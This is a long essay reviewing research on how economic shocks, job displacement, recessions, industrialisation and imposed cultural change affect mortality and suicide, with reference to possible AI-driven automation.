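Christopher Ruhm thinks the drugs themselves explain most of the increase in drug deaths. In *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (2019), he compared changes in county economies between 1999 and 2015 with changes in drug deaths. Deaths rose more in counties in relative economic decline, but most of the link disappeared once he adjusted for other differences between counties. Economic change explained less than a tenth of the rise, and quite possibly none of it.

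Case and Deaton reply that they had already rejected the explanation he tests. They also object that he counts suicides by drugs as overdoses and leaves out the largest category of liver deaths linked to drinking, both of which make the crisis look more like a drug problem. Among white Americans aged 25 to 64, suicide rose in every state between 1999 and 2015, and alcohol-related liver deaths rose in all but two. Opioid supply can't easily explain these increases. But the effect of long-term decline is much harder to test than that of a recession, because the decline affected most of the country over several decades, leaving no obvious comparison group.

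The evidence for supply comes from differences in state prescribing rules. In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that released its dose over 12 hours, but users who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. Purdue marketed it heavily to family doctors, falsely claiming that it carried little risk of abuse. At the time, doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to write prescriptions for such drugs on a three-part form, one part of which went to a state monitoring agency. Purdue's own research found that doctors in these states disliked the forms and would rarely prescribe the drug, and recommended marketing it only in other states.

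*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to estimate OxyContin's effect on overdose deaths. In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution per person was less than half as high in the five states as in the rest of the country. Overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before 1996, but then rose much faster in the other states. Those states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had required the forms at the launch. When Purdue made the pill harder to crush in 2010, many users switched to heroin, and the gap in overdose deaths kept growing because of heroin and the synthetic opioid fentanyl. Suicides and alcohol deaths did not follow the same pattern.

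Evans and Lieber reach a similar conclusion about prescribing in general in *Prescription for Disaster* (2025). They find that counties with more people on disability insurance in 1990 had a larger rise in drug deaths after 2000. They interpret the disability rate as a measure of chronic pain, and estimate that drug deaths in 2015 would have been 43% lower if doctors had kept to the prescribing habits of 1995. Economic decline could still have contributed, because people also claim disability insurance when local jobs disappear, and the 1990 rate may partly reflect factory closures in the 1980s.

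It would be a mistake to add up these percentages and attribute the rest to despair, because some deaths happen only when both causes are present. Suppose a town has 100 overdose deaths, and 30 of the people who died started taking opioids only because they had lost their jobs and a doctor was willing to prescribe them. Either saving the jobs or stricter prescribing would have prevented those 30 deaths, so a study of job losses and a study of prescribing would each correctly count all 30.

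Pierce and Schott's results look like this kind of interaction. Only overdose deaths clearly rose in the exposed counties, whereas despair alone should also have raised suicides and deaths from liver disease. Ruhm's figure of less than a tenth is compatible with a serious effect in the towns that lost the most jobs, because a large local effect may explain little of a national epidemic. The 112 counties in the car plant study accounted for only 3.4% of the country's opioid deaths, and most of those counties kept their plants.

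Both sets of results bear on Alexander's theory that dislocation causes addiction. In the car plant study, closures worsened people's prospects while the national drug supply stayed the same, and deaths rose, as he would predict. In the study of prescription forms, the supply of a drug varied with the paperwork required, while people's social ties presumably did not, and deaths differed by about a third. Alexander can answer that the drug mainly reached people who were already dislocated, but a theory that gives the drug a minor role would not have predicted such a large difference.

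Addiction may also cause economic decline, since people who are addicted find it harder to keep a job. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2026) treats hardship as one of the opioid epidemic's lasting effects. Simple comparisons of poor and rich counties can't separate the two directions of causation, but the trade and plant closure studies largely can, because opioids did not cause Chinese imports.

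The prescription forms are also a rare example of a rule that slowed the spread of a new product. All five states had dropped them by 2004, yet more than a decade later their overdose deaths were still growing more slowly than in other states. Indiana and Michigan had ended similar programmes two years before OxyContin arrived, and their deaths rose much as they did in states that never had one. A temporary barrier at the start therefore seems to have had lasting benefits. It worked by reducing total use of a dangerous drug rather than by spreading the same use over a longer period.

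### The speed of a local loss

Exposure studies measure the size of a local shock but seldom its speed. A county that loses 5,000 jobs in one year can end the decade with the same exposure as a county that loses 500 a year for ten years. Pierce and Schott suggest that the change in trade law did more harm because it was abrupt and many workers had to find new jobs at once. This is plausible, but they had no gradual version of the change to compare it with.

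Comparing the studies also doesn't settle whether faster job losses do more harm. Deaths rose after sudden plant closures, but they also rose as robots spread over 14 years, so harm apparently doesn't require a sudden regional shock. A gradual regional trend can still be sudden for an individual worker, though, because a factory may install all its robots in one summer. The studies also cover different ages and causes of death, so their results can't show whether faster losses killed more people per job lost.

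The decline of coal mining in Germany and Britain comes closer to a comparison of speeds. The Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, had close to half a million mining workers in the late 1950s, and its last pit closed in December 2018. Britain still had about 170 state-owned pits when its miners went on strike in 1984, and most had closed ten years later. But the German government subsidised the Ruhr's mines for decades, and the companies shed workers largely through early retirement and transfers to other pits. If the British coalfields fared worse, either Germany's slower pace or its better protection of miners could explain the difference.

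American coalfields also lost jobs from the 1980s onwards, with effects similar in kind to those of the China shock but different in size. Less-educated workers moved away from the coalfields, whereas many factory workers hit by the China shock stayed where they were.

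## Displaced workers and recessions

Most economists who have followed individual workers for years after a layoff find that losing a job raises a person's risk of dying. Others have compared whole regions in good and bad years and find that fewer people die when unemployment rises. Both findings can be true, since regional death rates also include people who kept their jobs. This matters for AI because automation could cause layoffs like those in a recession without the side effects of recessions that save lives.

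### Following workers after a layoff

Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and its steel firms laid off many men who had expected to stay until they retired. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) links a 5% sample of the state's earnings records to national death records up to 2006. It covers 21,573 men born between 1930 and 1959 who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counts a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce a year later was at least 30% below its peak. By this definition, 7,256 of the men were displaced.

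In the year after displacement, these men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected from their age and earlier earnings. Twenty years later the rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The raw death rates, before any adjustment, show how the gap developed:

| Deaths per 1,000 men a year | Displaced | Not displaced | Difference |
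|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.15 | 3.67 | 1.48 (40%) |
| 1994–99 | 8.11 | 7.05 | 1.06 (15%) |
| 2000–06 | 11.91 | 10.27 | 1.64 (16%) |

The gap shrank as a percentage, but death rates rise with age, so there were as many additional deaths in the last period as in the first. A study that stopped after five years would miss much of the harm.

Employers may lay off people who are already unwell, so poor health could be a cause of job loss rather than a result of it. Sullivan and von Wachter adjusted for how much each man earned before the layoffs and how much his pay varied, and compared men within the same firm. They also left out men who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who died while employed would otherwise look like one who had lost his job.

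Their most convincing check compares everyone who had worked at a firm with a mass layoff, including those who stayed, with everyone at stable firms. Because it includes the whole workforce, the comparison doesn't depend on whether firms dismissed their less healthy workers. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of losing his job by about 30 percentage points. If the death rate across such firms were 4.5% higher, for example, and the men who stayed were unharmed, the death rate among those who lost their jobs would be about 15% higher. Scaled up this way, the actual results were about as large as the main estimates.

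Lost pay is the most likely link between the layoffs and the later deaths. Displaced men earned roughly 40% less than expected in the first year and still about 15% less after 11 years. In this sample, 10% lower earnings were associated with about 5% higher mortality, so a lasting pay cut of 15% to 20% could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run increase in deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter do not conclude that low pay itself caused the deaths, because something else, such as depression, could both reduce earnings and shorten life.

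### Plant closures in Europe

When a whole plant closes, everyone there loses their job regardless of health, which removes most of the selection problem. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) identified every workplace that closed in Sweden in 1987 or 1988 and followed the workers for 12 years. Displaced men and women were more likely to be hospitalized for alcohol-related conditions, and displaced men were also more likely to be hospitalized after traffic accidents and self-harm. Non-fatal heart attacks and strokes did not increase, but the study did not count fatal ones. *Mortality, Morbidity and Occupational Decline* reports that a separate study by Eliason and Storrie found a 44% higher risk of death in the first four years.

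Danish results have changed over time. In *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006) found no increase in hospital stays for stress-related disease, and judged their data large enough to reveal even a small one. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) used records on everyone in Denmark from 1980 to 2006 to study men with steady work histories. It compared men who lost their jobs when plants closed with men at surviving plants, giving more weight to those who resembled the workers at closing plants. The men who lost their jobs were more likely to die overall, and specifically from circulatory disease and suicide.

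*Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that sudden firm closures in the Netherlands raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. A study of workplace closures and downsizing in Finland, however, found no increase in deaths. On balance, the European evidence supports an effect, at least in the first few years. It is less clear that the effect lasts as long as it did in Pennsylvania, where men had less protection. Many Europeans keep their health insurance when they lose a job, and they usually lose less pay.

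Another comparison suggests that protection matters, though it covers all unemployed people, including those who lost work because they were ill. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* reports that unemployed people in the United States were 2.4 times as likely to die as people in work, compared with 1.4 times in Germany. Americans without unemployment benefits or much education had some of the worst outcomes.

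*Are some populations resilient to recessions* reports that in Finnish records for 1989 to 2007, alcohol was involved in 19% of deaths among people who had recently lost their jobs and 8% among those in stable employment. Suicide accounted for 17% of deaths in the first group and 12% in the second. Part of the difference must come from heavy drinkers being more likely to lose their jobs. The harm may also reach people who never lost a job themselves. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, documents health effects that spill over between partners after a layoff.

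### Fewer deaths when unemployment rises

Christopher Ruhm's influential 2000 paper *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* compared American states over time and found that deaths fell in years when a state's unemployment rose. Other researchers found the same pattern in Canada and several European countries. Ruhm's explanation was that people with less work smoke less and have more time to exercise and look after themselves. But the pattern weakened in the United States in the two decades before the 2007–09 recession, as Ruhm and others showed.

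Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, tested the idea on that recession, known as the Great Recession. Unemployment rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the least affected quarter of American commuting zones and 6.7 points in the worst affected quarter. For each additional point, a zone's age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5% (standard error 0.15). The average rise was 4.6 points, which implies 2.3% fewer deaths a year. The reduction appeared immediately and lasted at least ten years, although the estimate for 2010 to 2016 is much less certain. Before publishing, the economists surveyed more than 300 experts. Half predicted that the recession had raised mortality, and only 27% predicted that it had lowered it.

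People aged 65 and over accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided, and cardiovascular disease for nearly half. Road deaths and suicides also fell. The whole reduction occurred among people with no more than a high school diploma. Cancer deaths did not change, which is reassuring because a population miscount would have made them appear to fall too. The effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.37% per point, when the researchers followed older people by where they had lived in 2003 so that migration could not distort the result.

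Ruhm's explanation doesn't fit these results well. Most of the people who avoided death were past working age and lost little or no income, and healthier habits should take years to show their full effect. Finkelstein and colleagues think cleaner air is a better explanation. Factories, power stations and vehicles emit less when the economy shrinks. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 1.7% fall in fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. They estimated the share of avoided deaths explained by cleaner air in three ways, and got about 17% to 35%, 20%, and potentially all. These estimates vary so widely that they support only the conclusion that pollution played a substantial part. Finkelstein and colleagues found no sign that better nursing home care or less infectious disease contributed.

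Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's study of NAFTA found that losing factories saves fewer lives than losing other employers. If cleaner air were the only factor, the opposite should be true. One possible explanation is that losing factory work does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of cleaner air.

The regional comparison also misses any harm that the stock market crash did to the whole country. American death rates declined more slowly after the recession than before it, and nobody knows whether the recession contributed.

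Other studies disagree with Finkelstein and colleagues, finding harm rather than benefit. *Unemployment and Mortality* tracked more than 16,000 Americans from the 1980s and 1990s and found that a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment increased working-age men's chance of dying within a year by 6%. Job loss alone can't explain an increase that large. If one more man in every 100 lost his job and his risk of dying doubled, the group's death rate would rise by only about 1%. Either men who kept their jobs also became more likely to die, or the estimate is too high.

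Some of the harm may appear too late for most studies of recessions to measure. *Recessions, Older Workers, and Longevity* finds that Americans who went through a recession in their late fifties lived shorter lives, after several years with less work, health insurance and medical care. People who first look for work during a recession also have higher death rates decades later, according to research that Finkelstein and colleagues cite.

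### How both findings can be true

Sullivan and von Wachter argue that their results are compatible with Ruhm's, because long-serving workers who lose their jobs are a small part of the population, while recessions affect everyone.

Imagine a region of one million people where 8,000 die in a normal year. More than 8 million Americans lost their jobs in the Great Recession, according to the economist Ann Huff Stevens. That was about 2.7% of the population, equivalent to 27,000 people in this region. If 4 in every 1,000 of them would have died in a normal year, and losing their jobs raises that rate by 75%, the middle of the Pennsylvania range, there would be 81 additional deaths in the first year.

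Finkelstein and colleagues' estimate implies that total deaths in the region fall by 2.3%, or 184. That net figure includes the 81 extra deaths among displaced workers, so the recession must have prevented about 265 deaths in other ways. Spread over a million people, that lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 3,800. This is less than a tenth of the increase for each displaced worker, but it applies to so many more people that total deaths still fall. The 81 deaths are probably an overestimate, since many of the 8 million had not held their jobs for long and presumably lost less.

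### When the balance would turn

| Illustrative region of one million, first year | Extra deaths among displaced workers | Deaths prevented by lower activity | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession like 2007–09 | 81 | 265 | 184 fewer deaths |
| Same layoffs, no fall in activity | 81 | 0 | 81 more deaths |
| Four times the layoffs, same fall in activity | 324 | 265 | 59 more deaths |

A deeper recession of the same kind would not necessarily change the result, because pollution would fall further as layoffs rose. Finkelstein and colleagues found that deaths fell roughly in proportion to the rise in unemployment in both mildly and badly affected places, with no threshold, at least within the range of the Great Recession. But they also cite a study by Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, in which small recessions were associated with fewer deaths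 and large ones with more. So the proportional pattern may not hold in a severe enough recession.

Fast automation is closer to the second row of the table. A firm that replaces its staff with machines can produce as much as before or more, so its suppliers, lorries and power stations keep running. Fewer people would commute, which might prevent some road deaths, but these made up only about 7% of the fall in mortality during the Great Recession. Past recessions are therefore poor evidence that mass layoffs caused by AI would not harm a population's health. Because output would be higher than in a recession, governments would have more money to protect the people who lose their jobs. Randomised trials can test whether such support improves their health.

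A recession's net effect on mortality also depends on how long the harm lasts, and it looks worse when measured in years of life instead of deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that a shock the size of the Great Recession gave 1 in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life, an average of about two weeks each. A worker displaced in mid-career in Pennsylvania lost 1 to 1.5 years. If everyone gained two weeks, losses that large among only 2.7% to 4% of the population would cancel the gain, and about 2.7% of Americans lost their jobs. The recession may still have added years of life overall, because many of these people probably lost less than the Pennsylvanians and because the regional estimate already includes deaths among them in the first ten years. But the margin is much narrower than the yearly count of deaths suggests. Automation that permanently removed the work people were trained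 for could cause a net loss of years of life even if pollution fell.

### Losing work at the same time as many others

All of this assumes that the harm to each displaced worker doesn't depend on how many others lose their jobs. The harm could well be greater when many people compete for the same vacancies, as in Levy Yeyati's model of a retraining queue. It could also be smaller, because people who lose their jobs in a slump may blame themselves less, face less stigma and know more people in the same position. People unemployed in a slump are also healthier on average than those unemployed in good times, when a larger share lost work through illness. That would make unemployment look less deadly in a slump even if it harmed each person just as much.

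*Misery Loves Company* (Roelfs, Shor and colleagues, 2015) combined 62 estimates from 36 studies in 15 countries. On average, unemployed people were 62% more likely to die than people in work. This excess hardly varied with the national unemployment rate, which ranged from 0.7% to 29.6%. It also showed no clear link to the change in that rate since the previous year, the measure closest to the pace of job loss. Individual studies disagree, and some from Finland found less excess mortality among people who lost their jobs when unemployment was high.

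The combined result is weak evidence against a threshold. Only 11 of the 62 estimates came from times when unemployment was above 10%. The best estimate was that each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the relative risk by about 1%, which is compatible with no effect but would add up to about 10% over ten points. National unemployment can also be low even when nearly everyone in one town has lost their job at once.

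The Pennsylvania study is closer to that situation. The effect on each displaced man was no smaller when his firm laid off a larger share of its workers. Sullivan and von Wachter also repeated their firm-level comparison using only firms whose workforce had dropped suddenly, and found a similar long-run effect. This doesn't cleanly test speed, because the original group of firms already included sudden drops as well as gradual declines.

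If the harm to each displaced worker does not depend on how many others lose their jobs, a slower pace would reduce total harm only by replacing some layoffs with retirements and voluntary moves, or by delaying layoffs until workers are old enough to be harmed less. In Pennsylvania, the long-run increase in deaths was close to zero for men displaced after 60, who were nearer to pensions and public health insurance. If that pattern holds, a firm that waited five years before cutting a 57-year-old man's job would spare him most of the long-run risk, but the same delay would do little for a 35-year-old.

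## Industrialisation, fast growth and imposed cultural change

A five-year delay can spare a worker close to retirement, but some economic changes last longer than a working life. Britain's industrialisation took most of a century. Japan and South Korea went through a similar change several times as fast after 1950, yet their life expectancy rose at some of the fastest rates on record. This suggests that speed is not the main cause of harm, since otherwise the Japanese and South Koreans should have suffered more than the British did.

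### Stagnant wages in Britain

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) concludes in *Engels’ pause* that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

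| Britain | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages did worst in a period of fairly slow growth. Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker grew at little more than half the rate of the next 30 years, and real wages did not grow. A fixed limit on the pace of growth can't explain this, because growth was faster after 1830, when wages began to rise.

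Allen argues that new machines made capital more valuable when the country did not yet have enough of it. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Owners reinvested much of their profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages grew along with output. On this account, the strain came from acceleration. Growth due to better technology rose from 0.19% a year before 1800 to 0.69% afterwards, and the economy needed decades of saving to adjust. Once it had adjusted, it coped with an even faster rate of 0.94%.

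The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than these figures show, and that workers therefore gained more than owners did. Allen finds Clark's estimates unconvincing. Others accept that wages stagnated but blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, the stagnation had little to do with the speed of industrialisation.

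### Death in the growing towns

*Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Szreter and Mooney, 1998) argued that life expectancy in Britain's largest towns fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter saw this as an example of a general sequence in which rapid growth can lead to disruption, deprivation, disease and death. Growth breaks up the arrangements people rely on, such as neighbours, parish relief and a known place in the community. Those who lose this support become poor and crowd into unhealthy housing, where infections spread and kill them. Szreter holds that growth always causes disruption, but that whether deprivation, disease and death follow depends on politics.

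The evidence for a sudden fall in life expectancy is thin. Davenport (2020) points out in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* that the 1830s figure comes from Glasgow alone and the 1840s figure from Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool estimate uses deaths from a single year, and the Manchester estimate leaves out the healthier edges of the district. Davenport uses seven years of deaths and whole districts, and estimates that life expectancy in seven large English towns averaged 33 years in 1838–44. It was still 33 in the 1860s and reached 39 in the 1890s.

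Davenport does find that death rates among children aged one to four rose from the 1830s onwards, but they also rose in places that industry had hardly touched. In 1825–37, the average risk of dying between the first and fifth birthdays was about 76 per 1,000 in eight English parishes with usable records. In 1838–44, it was 96 per 1,000 in the surrounding districts. One of the sharpest rises was around Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Child deaths also rose in Stockholm, which was barely growing. Davenport attributes much of the increase to a deadlier strain of scarlet fever that spread through Europe and North America.

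Scarlet fever probably can't explain the whole increase. It caused about 7% of deaths at these ages in Manchester and Glasgow around 1840, and about 15% in England and Wales in the 1860s. If hardly any children had died of it before, its arrival would have raised deaths by roughly 8% to 17%, but deaths in the eight places rose by about 27%. Szreter and Mooney objected that the timing and geography of the disease did not fit, and that Davenport had used a different method from theirs. In a reply, *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021), Davenport applied their method and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy. Nobody has comparable figures for large English towns before 1838, so a smaller fall remains possible.

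Davenport's longer-run evidence also counts against a simple link between rapid urban growth and higher mortality. In the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died before their first birthday. From about 1760 to 1820, the industrial towns grew very quickly and urban survival improved. By 1850, infant mortality even in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier.

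Fast urban growth could still cause deaths without making any town deadlier, because it moved people into towns that were already dangerous. In the 1850s life expectancy in the centres of large towns was 3 to 11 years lower than in the more rural districts beside them. Slower migration would have exposed fewer people to this danger before the towns became safer. This is one of the better historical arguments for delay, but it depends on the danger being temporary.

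Height is a third measure, since children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. Records of soldiers and prisoners suggest that British people born in the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born earlier. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz suspect that the samples changed, rather than the population. As civilian pay improves, tall and healthy men have better options than the army, so the recruits get shorter. *Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* (2018) replies that so many independent samples of men and women are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction. A shared bias would be less of a coincidence if the same kind of growth changed who enlisted in each country. Davenport notes that French and Swedish conscripts, who had no choice about enlisting, grew steadily taller over the century even though child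 deaths rose there too.

### Who would pay for the sewers

Whether or not British towns became deadlier in the 1830s, they stayed deadly for another 40 years. Output per worker was growing by only about 1% a year, but crowding and dirty water can kill people whether an economy grows quickly or slowly. The towns needed drains and clean water, and for decades the people who controlled their budgets refused to pay for them.

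Szreter, in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, argues that England began industrialising with unusually good protection for the poor. Since the seventeenth century every parish had taxed property to support them, which helped end deaths from famine and made it safer for people to leave the land for wages. Growth then undermined this system. Town authorities did not recognise migrants as belonging to any parish, and many migrants avoided asking for help for fear of being sent back to the countryside. In 1834 Parliament rewrote the Poor Law so that people without work had to enter a workhouse, and spending on relief fell from about 2% of national income to 1%. England therefore had less capacity to absorb change in the 1840s than in 1800.

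Voting rules made matters worse. Szreter explains in *Health and Wealth* that a reform of 1835 gave control of town councils to small property owners, who paid the local taxes and voted to keep them low. Parliament used the Public Health Act of 1848 to try to push towns into building water and sewerage systems, but most resisted. Towns invested on a large scale only in the 1870s, after many working men who did not pay these taxes directly had gained the local vote. In Birmingham, the industrialist Joseph Chamberlain won their support for a programme of public spending. The council borrowed to buy local monopolies and used the profits to pay for health and social services.

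Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*, tested whether this spending saved lives. Chapman measured each town's investment by its outstanding debt per person, since councils borrowed for nearly all such projects, and compared changes in debt with changes in death rates. Investment explained about 30% of the fall in urban mortality. But towns with worse health may have invested more, which would hide part of the benefit. To address this, Chapman used each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current investment, which raised the estimate to between 54% and 60%.

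The higher figure is less certain, because sewers last for decades and earlier spending could have saved lives directly. But other checks suggest that investment had some effect. It was unrelated to deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect, and to deaths in the rural parts of the same districts. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, used records of towns' actual spending. They linked water supplies to fewer deaths among infants and children between 1845 and 1884, and sewers to lower overall mortality after 1880. Scarlet fever also became much less deadly after 1870, in both crowded and sparsely populated districts, so public works do not explain all of the fall in mortality.

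In Szreter's account, as in Ogburn's history of accident law, the remedy arrived decades after the danger. Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant, recommended arterial sewers and piped water in 1842. Towns could have begun building them then without slowing the factories.

### Faster growth in Japan and South Korea

According to Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), Japan's output per person grew by about 8% a year between 1950 and 1973, and South Korea's by about 6% a year between 1950 and 1998. The share of South Koreans working in farming, forestry and fishing fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year, more than five times as fast as in Britain.

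| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output | 0.6% to 1.1% per worker, 1800–1860 | About 8% per person, 1950–73 | About 6% per person, 1950–98 |
| Share of workers in agriculture | 36% in 1801, 22% in 1851 | 48% in 1950, 19% in 1970 | 63% in 1963, 18% in 1990 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 33 years in seven large English towns, both in 1838–44 and in the 1860s | Men: 50 in 1947, 69 in 1970. Women: 54 in 1947, 75 in 1970 | 52 in 1960, 62 in 1970, 79 in 2005 |

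The Japanese figures come from *Life expectancy and healthy life expectancy of Japan* and *Health Policy in Japan*, and the South Korean ones from *Stagnation of life expectancy in Korea in 2018*. Part of the early gain in both countries was recovery from war, but that can't explain the decades of improvement that followed. *The setting of the rising sun* reports that Japan had the longest life expectancy in the world by the late 1980s.

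In the 1950s and 1960s, most of Japan's gain came from fewer deaths among infants from stomach infections and pneumonia and among young adults from tuberculosis, according to *Secondary Data Analysis of National Surveys in Japan Toward Improving Population Health*. The same kinds of disease had killed many people in Manchester. *Lessons learned from the history of postgraduate medical training in Japan* describes how the American-led occupation rebuilt Japan's public health services after 1945 and introduced reforms that made society more equal. From 1961 everyone in Japan had health insurance. Better government is only part of the difference, because Japan also had antibiotics and vaccines that Victorian councils could not have obtained.

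Workers in both countries also became much richer as their jobs changed. A farmer's son who moved to a factory in Osaka in 1960 left behind a familiar way of life, but he could expect his pay to rise almost every year, which a weaver's son in Lancashire in 1810 could not. The two transitions therefore differed in their effect on workers' pay as well as in their speed.

Rising averages can hide serious harm. At Minamata in southern Japan, a chemical company discharged mercury into the sea until 1968 and poisoned thousands of people who ate the fish. South Korea now has the highest suicide rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The rate was 24.8 per 100,000 people in 2023, compared with an OECD average of 10.9 (Park, 2026, for the Korean broadcaster KNN). *Cancer, heart disease, pneumonia top South Korea's causes of death in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the national rate, which is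 not adjusted for age, as 27.8 in 2025. Suicide was the leading cause of death from the teens to the forties that year. The overall rate had fallen, but the teenage rate was the highest on record, according to *Suicide leads causes of death among teens to 40s, cancer from 50s* (Jun, 2026).

The timing of changes in suicide rates in South Korea and Japan does not fit Durkheim's theory that fast growth itself drives people to suicide. South Korea's recorded rate was still below 10 per 100,000 in 1990, after 25 years of very fast growth. It jumped during the financial crisis of 1997–98 and peaked at over 30 around 2010, when the economy was growing much more slowly. Japan's rate fell from about 26 in 1958 to about 14 in the late 1960s, during the fastest growth in its history.

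A delayed effect is harder to rule out. South Koreans who moved to the cities in the 1960s and 1970s often left their parents behind, and the public pension did not cover the whole population until 1999. Many people reached old age without a decent pension or the family support their own parents had received. This could help explain why suicide became so common among older South Koreans, but it can't explain the record rate among teenagers, who were born long after the fastest growth.

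### Suicide after resettlement

Rapid change brought the Inuit longer lives but also many more suicides. In the decades after the Second World War, the governments of Canada and Denmark drew Inuit families out of small hunting camps and villages and into larger settlements with schools, clinics and shops. Officials, mostly from the south, made the main decisions. Deaths from tuberculosis fell sharply, but suicide, which had been rare among the young, became one of the leading causes of death among young men. In Greenland, the suicide rate passed 100 per 100,000 in the 1980s.

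Jack Hicks (2007), in *The social determinants of elevated rates of suicide among Inuit youth*, noticed that suicide among young Inuit began to rise in Alaska in the late 1960s, in Greenland in the 1970s and in the eastern Canadian Arctic in the 1980s. Governments had intervened in Inuit life in roughly the same order, and in each region the people most affected belonged to the first generation to grow up in the new settlements. The staggered timing makes it unlikely that a worldwide trend among young people was responsible. But it can't show that slower resettlement would have been safer, because none of the three regions was resettled slowly.

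The Sámi of northern Norway can be partly compared with Inuit in Canada. They also lived under a long policy of assimilation, but it took effect over generations, and many Sámi had lived alongside Norwegians for centuries. Anne Silviken, Tor Haldorsen and Siv Kvernmo (2006) found that the Sámi suicide rate between 1970 and 1998 was 27% higher than that of the general population in the same region. The rate among Inuit in Canada has been several times the national one. This fits the idea that slower change does less harm, but the Sámi also had the Norwegian welfare state and much better access to work and medical care than Inuit did.

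Alcohol was part of the damage. Greenlanders drank little in the 1950s and very heavily in the 1980s, but consumption then fell back to about the Danish level. Suicide declined much less. One possible reason is that children who grew up with heavy drinkers carried the effects into adulthood, in which case the fall in consumption would help the next generation more than the present one. Alexander's account of alcoholism among Canada's indigenous peoples involves the same mixture of rapid change and coercion.

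### Communities that ran their own affairs

If loss of control causes the harm, communities that regain it should have fewer suicides. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998) tested this in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*. They reasoned that people take care of themselves because they expect to be the same person in the future. Adolescents, who are still working out what connects their past and future selves, are especially at risk if their culture has lost its connection with the past.

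Chandler and Lalonde studied youth suicides between 1987 and 1992 in British Columbia's 196 bands, which are officially recognised First Nations communities. They recorded whether each community had six things:

- a degree of self-government
- a history of pursuing claims to its traditional land
- control over schooling
- control over health services
- control over police and fire services
- buildings set aside for cultural use

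The more of these six factors a community had, the lower its youth suicide rate. Communities with none of the factors had 137.5 suicides per 100,000 young people a year, while communities with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government had the strongest link to lower rates. Chandler and Lalonde later found a similar pattern in youth suicides from 1993 to 2000.

All these communities belonged to peoples who had gone through colonisation and forced schooling, yet their suicide rates differed enormously. This is good evidence that rapid cultural change does not doom every community it reaches. But the communities were small, which makes their individual rates unreliable. Suppose a band has 100 young people and the true risk is 100 suicides per 100,000 people a year. The expected number of suicides over five years is 0.5, so about 60% of such bands would have none by chance, and a single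 death would give a band a rate of 200 per 100,000. More than half of the bands in the study had no youth suicides, which is roughly what chance would produce even if every band had the same risk.

Grouping the bands by their number of markers reduces this problem, and the repeated result makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole pattern. Its cause is still unclear. A community with capable leaders, more money or fewer family crises may find it easier both to win control of its school and to protect its children. Repeated suicides may also leave people too exhausted to negotiate with the government. Laurence Kirmayer and colleagues (2007), in *Suicide Among Aboriginal People in Canada*, also questioned the label, because most of the markers measure local control and are weak evidence of whether people keep up their language or customs.

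Nunavut suggests that formal self-government is not enough. This mostly Inuit Canadian territory has had its own government since 1999, but its suicide rate has remained roughly ten times the national rate. Housing is overcrowded, mental health care is scarce, and people from southern Canada still fill many professional posts. Many of those at risk also grew up with parents who went through the resettlement and the schools.

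### What the choice of cases hides

Death rates in Britain's towns stayed high during slow growth, and life expectancy in Japan rose during very fast growth. Speed is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, but it could still make harm more likely where incomes are stagnant, public services are poor or outsiders make the decisions. Smoking, similarly, causes most cases of lung cancer, even though some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers do not.

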